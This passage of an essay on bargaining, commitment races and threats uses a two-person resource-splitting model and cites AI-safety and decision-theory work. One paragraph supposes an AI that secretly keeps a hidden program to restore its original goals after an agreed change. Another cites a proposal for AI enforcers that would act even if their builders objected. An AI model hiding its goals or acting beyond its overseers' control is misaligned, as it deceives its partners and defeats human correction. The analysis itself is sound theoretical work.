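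But Ana can become less willing to compromise without changing what she wants to do with her share. She might come to see anything below 0.7 as a disgrace, yet still divide whatever she wins between forests and medical research. Then v is 100%, and the objection does not apply. It deters people from adopting a new cause for tactical reasons, but not from becoming more rigid about the causes they already have.

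One change of goals may also lead to others. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance, each changing its goals to value both objects equally. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new values, the extra thumbtacks are worth it, so they agree. The original paperclip maximizer ends up hating paperclips, although it approved of every step. It could have protected itself by including in its new goals a refusal to accept any later change that its original goals would reject.

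Changing back afterwards would be better still for the original values. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might hide a program that later restores its old goals, and that others would trust the change less if they suspected this. Ana might similarly ask a friend to talk her out of her commitment once the AI has divided the resources. An AI that could read her memories would find the plan. Her best chance of avoiding detection would be to forget making it, but then she might also refuse to listen to the friend.

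### Commitment races

If Ana has become committed to 0.7 and Ben can see this before he makes his own choice, he gets 0.3 by staying flexible and nothing by committing too. Whoever commits first therefore gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3, so each has a reason to commit before the other does.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such agents are "bullies" because they threaten anybody who is likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats themselves. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

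An agent counts as committing first if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. An agent that keeps thinking about the other side may discover a commitment it then has to accommodate, so it is tempted to commit before it has thought enough.

In the two-person model, this temptation is strong. If Ana expects to get 0.3 by waiting and Ben has not made a commitment, she gains from rushing into a commitment to 0.7, even a badly chosen one, as long as what she wins keeps more than 43% of its worth under her original values.

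Well-intentioned commitments can still lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above what Nash's rule allows as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two AIs meet years later, they go to war.

The disagreement can be small. In the earlier example, Ana valued a share x at √x and Ben valued every part equally. Nash's rule gives Ana 0.33 and Ben 0.67, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ana 0.38 and Ben 0.62. If each insists on the rule that gives them more, their demands exceed the unit by only 0.05, but neither can give way.

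Kokotajlo says he holds these claims weakly. He expects commitment to be much easier for AIs than for people, because an AI can alter its code. After learning about one form of commitment, he resolved to adopt it for life, but was later glad he had been unable to bind himself.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that two superintelligent AIs in distant parts of the universe can avoid a race to commit first, even if each can learn the other's commitments by simulating it. Neither has to hurry, because each can refuse to look at the other's commitments until it has chosen its own. Both know that a greedy commitment risks being incompatible with the other's, so both should commit to demanding close to half.

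If two agents misjudge slightly, a graduated punishment keeps the loss small. Suppose each commits to 51% of a pie. Each first limits the other to 49%, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. Without the second step, an agent could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% if the other asked for only 30%, and would otherwise keep the 49% it could have had anyway.

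The same rule is much harsher when the overlap is large. If both people demand a share a, each gets 2 − 3a, which is 35% for demands of 55% and 20% for demands of 60%. If both demand two thirds or more, each gets nothing, so the rule would not help two people who had both committed to 70%.

The author became less confident in the solution within days. On April 13, 2025, the author put its chance of working at 75%, because an AI might accidentally imagine the other side accurately before committing. Three days later the author found a more serious flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment that lets it yield to anyone who became immovable before learning of the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't encourage people to become immovable if they don't know about it. But if many agents reason this way, becoming immovable early is a winning strategy again. The author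 now defends the scheme only as a way to stop small overlaps from turning into disasters.

A commenter on the essay suggests instead that if somebody turns into a "rock" that can't negotiate, refusing the rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become one. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor draws a similar distinction. A sensible driver swerves for a car that never had a steering wheel, but that is no reason to reward a driver who had other options.

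An AI that administers a bargain could apply this principle by treating Ana as the flexible person who decided to change. She would get half, so cultivating the commitment would gain her nothing. But the AI would have to trace the history of her values. Suppose 2% of people are uncompromising by upbringing or conviction and another 8% have made themselves so. If the AI couldn't tell them apart, it would either reward the 8% or penalize the 2%, who did nothing strategic. The principle would be harder to apply if a parent raised a child in a rigid creed to increase the family's influence, because the child would be entirely sincere.

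The AI could also use people's values as they stood before anyone had heard of the bargain. This would end the race, unless people knew the date in advance and hurried to change their values before it. The AI would have to reconstruct old values from memories and records. It would also discard honest changes of mind, although idealization might recover those that reflection would have produced anyway. Yudkowsky published his proposal in 2004, so a suitable date may already be in the past, but many people alive today had not been born by then.

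### Caring more can make someone easier to threaten

Caring intensely about an issue is different from refusing to compromise over it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources for things he considers worthless. The more he cares, the more he will give up. A group that follows Novikov's example and makes itself care deeply about animals may therefore lose resources unless it also becomes unwilling to give in to threats.

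Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about bargaining between moral views, apart from the risk of threats. One group might want a pleasant life for people in our own galaxy, while another wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. But on many moral views, bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, so carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

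In the two-person model, a negative fallback payoff represents threats that are carried out when both sides clash. If that payoff is −0.5 rather than 0, each side commits to 0.7 with probability 20% instead of 40%, and its expected payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.46. If it is −9.5, a loss nineteen times the value of an even split, each side commits only 2% of the time. They then clash once in 2,500 cases, and each expects 0.496.

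This is reassuring only if people judge each other correctly. If each underestimated the other's willingness to commit and so committed 10% of the time, their expected payoff would fall to 0.40. If each committed 40% of the time, as they do when a clash brings nothing, it would fall to −1.10. When clashes are harsher, smaller misjudgments are enough to cause large losses.

Some people may not be deterred at all. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) roughly estimates that 6% to 12% of the world's population are fanatics, judging mainly by support for ideological violence. According to the report, many fanatics treat certain values as sacred and see any compromise on them as betrayal, and trying to bargain over such values can backfire. If 12% of the people Ana might face were committed to 0.7 and the rest were flexible, she would still expect more from committing (0.62) than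 from staying flexible (0.48). That would be too few fanatics to discourage imitators, though people who support violence don't necessarily insist on a fixed share.

Fanatics also have trouble making deals. Their threats are more credible than other people's, but their promises are less credible because partners know that they consider outsiders evil. A group that cultivated such hostility might gain from threats and then find that nobody would trade with it. An AI that enforced every agreement would remove much of this disadvantage.

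The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying *safe Pareto improvements*, changes in how agents bargain that aim to make clashes less harmful without altering anyone's demands. Keeping demands fixed is essential because, in the two-person model, people commit more often when a clash harms them less.

### Agreeing before anyone has changed

If Ana and Ben signed a binding agreement to split the unit evenly before either cultivated a commitment, each would get 0.5 instead of 0.42. Once Ana is committed and Ben is not, she expects 0.7, so she has no reason to sign.

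Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar case for early deals between rival powers. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. If each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each of them 5,000. But if one side's chance of winning rises above about 92%, it will prefer the gamble to an even split, so some agreements are possible only while both sides are uncertain.

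People may also become harder to satisfy as they get richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people today would be content with a modest amount of certain goods. Once they are very rich, they may value each further unit as much as the last, so satisfying them would take far more. An early bargain could therefore leave people less to fight over and less time to harden their values.

An early agreement would have to bind people whose values later changed. A flexible Ana might sign for half, become committed to 0.7 and then think it disgraceful to have signed. The 2026 essay suggests that the parties could hand enforcement to AI systems that would punish a breach even if their builders objected. Like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, this would give up freedom of choice, but both sides would do it to rule out later commitments. The essay acknowledges that such systems would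 be untested and that each side might struggle to verify the other's.

People might also sign away too much before they understood its value. In the 1990s, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had little investing experience and were struggling with very high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

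One of several safeguards the essay proposes would cancel a deal if a later AI found that a signer had seriously misjudged it when signing. That AI would have to consider only what the signers could have known and wanted at the time. If it also considered what they wanted later, Ana could escape the deal by changing her values.

Another safeguard would limit how much people can commit, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. This would protect them from ruinous mistakes, but it would leave the other 90% to a later bargain. Against a flexible Ben, a commitment to 0.7 would still gain Ana 0.18 of the whole, compared with 0.20 without an early agreement.
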